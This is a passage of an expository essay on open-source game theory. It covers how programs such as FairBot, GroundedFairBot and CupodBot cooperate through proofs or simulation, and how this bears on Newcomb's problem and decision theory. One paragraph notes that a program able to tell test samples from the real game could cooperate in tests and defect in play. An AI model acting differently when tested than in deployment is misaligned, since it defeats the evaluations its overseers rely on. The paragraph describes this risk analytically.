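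Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough. A single argument covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the proof, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. The length limit therefore grows much faster than the proof that has to fit within it.

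The result also holds for two different programs with different limits. Both limits must be above some threshold, each program must allow longer proofs for opponents with long code, and each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so searching them all would take far too long in practice.

### Simulations that end

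Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids proofs by changing one line of the program that simulates its opponent:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with a small probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of stopping at once. The chance that the chain of simulations is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the chain lasts 100 runs on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 1,000 is about one in 23,000. The last run cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every earlier run copies that result, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

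This safeguard lowers GroundedFairBot's payoff only slightly. Against DefectBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates by mistake 1% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.99 instead of 1. DefectBot gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, much less than the 2 that a cooperative program would have got. Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

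The method is harder to use with more players. In a three-player game, each run would simulate two opponents, each of those would start two more runs, and the runs would multiply faster than they stopped. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving every run the same list of random numbers. Each run checks the first number, stops if it is below ε, and otherwise passes on the rest of the list, so all the branches stop at the same depth. With shared random numbers, simulation can support every outcome that exact copy tests can. Without them, it can't support all of these outcomes, because players who simulate a suspected cheat may get different results and fail to punish the cheat together.

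### How the methods compare

Programs that use different methods can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot cooperates with GroundedFairBot. GroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. If there is a proof that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so GroundedFairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and FairBot finds it and cooperates.

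PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with GroundedFairBot, because GroundedFairBot doesn't always defect against DefectBot. If ε is 0.01, PrudentBot must accept a 99% chance of defection against DefectBot. With that change, every pairing of the three programs leads to mutual cooperation. CliqueBot defects against all three, and they defect against it.

| Program | What it checks | Main difficulty |
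|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Whether the opponent's text is identical | People must agree on the exact text beforehand |
| FairBot | Whether the opponent provably cooperates | Many programs are hard to prove anything about |
| GroundedFairBot | What the opponent does in a simulation | A small ε means many simulations |

In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld says that he likes the proof-based approach but wonders which programs one could prove things about in practice. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which anyone with the code can run but whose output may be impossible to prove anything about. Filan objects that simulation seems wasteful, because a chain of 100 runs only passes the same answer back and forth. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. The compiler would have to prove something simple about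 both programs to do this, so a practical system might combine proof and simulation.

Oesterheld also says that nobody has formally defined the robustness these programs are supposed to have. Differences in spacing and variable names clearly shouldn't matter, but it is less clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

These methods all assume that the programs can read or run each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. They prove that if each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the ordinary game. For the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program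 on sample inputs has this weakness if the program can tell the samples from the real game, because it can then cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. An agent that uses black-box tests to look for copies of itself faces the same risk.

### Cooperating programs are not always copies

These results show that cooperation doesn't require matching code. They don't show that it requires matching functions, or that matching functions are enough:

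| Programs | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Different functions, since only FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot | Both cooperate |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | Different functions | Both cooperate |
| CliqueBot and CliqueBot3 | Same function, different code | CliqueBot defects, CliqueBot3 cooperates |
| Two CupodBots | Same code | Both defect |
| FairBot and CupodBot | Same function after swapping "cooperate" and "defect" | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

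Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot. Swapping the two actions throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot, and swapping them throughout a proof in their formal system gives another valid proof of the same length. So one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the two take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A computer has checked their proof of this result. Pragmatic FDT, which appeals to this literature, would count the swap as a relabelling, but here FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

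Even FairBot1 and FairBot2 are functionally equivalent only against some opponents. They act alike against every modal agent. But if a program cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot1, FairBot1 will cooperate with it and FairBot2 will defect.

Another program in this literature comes closer to looking for copies. It cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of the statement are the same, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Oesterheld says in the interview that the proof remains fairly easy if the copy differs only in details such as spacing. But the program can also prove the statement about CooperateBot, which always cooperates. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post about a related version of FairBot, warns that "implies" in such conditions doesn't mean that one action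 depends on the other.

To tell CooperateBot from a real copy, a program would have to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Oesterheld notes that this brings back the difficulty of supposing that a program does something it doesn't do. He mentions that the question has a clearer meaning when programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. One could then replace each of the opponent's calls to the agent with a fixed action. This code substitution would again miss a rewritten copy of the agent inside the opponent.

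### What carries over to Newcomb's problem

Barasz and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma with readable source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy is close if the predictor reads the agent's code and fills the opaque box only if she can prove that the agent will take just that box. FairBot likewise cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Given a different agent, the predictor reads different code and may make a different prediction.

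FairBot's response to a defector is written into its code, so we can observe it by running FairBot against a defector. The program `agent2()` in Nesov's `world2()`, by contrast, has no inputs and reads nothing. The dispute is about whether it would still have matched the agent if the agent had returned something else. Substituting a different agent wouldn't settle this, because the new agent would no longer match `agent2()`.

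Critch argues that FairBot challenges causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so a causal decision theorist might say that either program would do better to print "defect" and collect 3. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, since no program can defect against FairBot and receive cooperation.

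Critch is right about the programs, but the reason is partly causal. A program that printed "defect" would have had different code, and FairBot would have read that code before deciding, so the person who submits a program causally affects what the opponent does. If the opponent has submitted FairBot, CDT itself recommends submitting a program that cooperates.

Oesterheld says in the interview that decision theory is about what a program should do when others are predicting and simulating it, while program games are about what code a person outside the game should submit. He finds the latter question less philosophical and considers the connection between the two unsettled. In a program game, CliqueBot, for instance, follows its code without weighing any payoffs, and only the person who submitted it had a reason to want that behaviour.

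The definition of a program equilibrium also follows CDT in holding the other person's program fixed when checking whether someone could gain by switching programs. If the psychological twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's example each submit a program, and neither program can see anything of the other, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, however alike the twins are. An FDT agent would cooperate, because it supposes that its twin's submission changes along with its own. Theorems about program equilibria can't show whether that supposition is correct, since they assume that the other submission stays the same.
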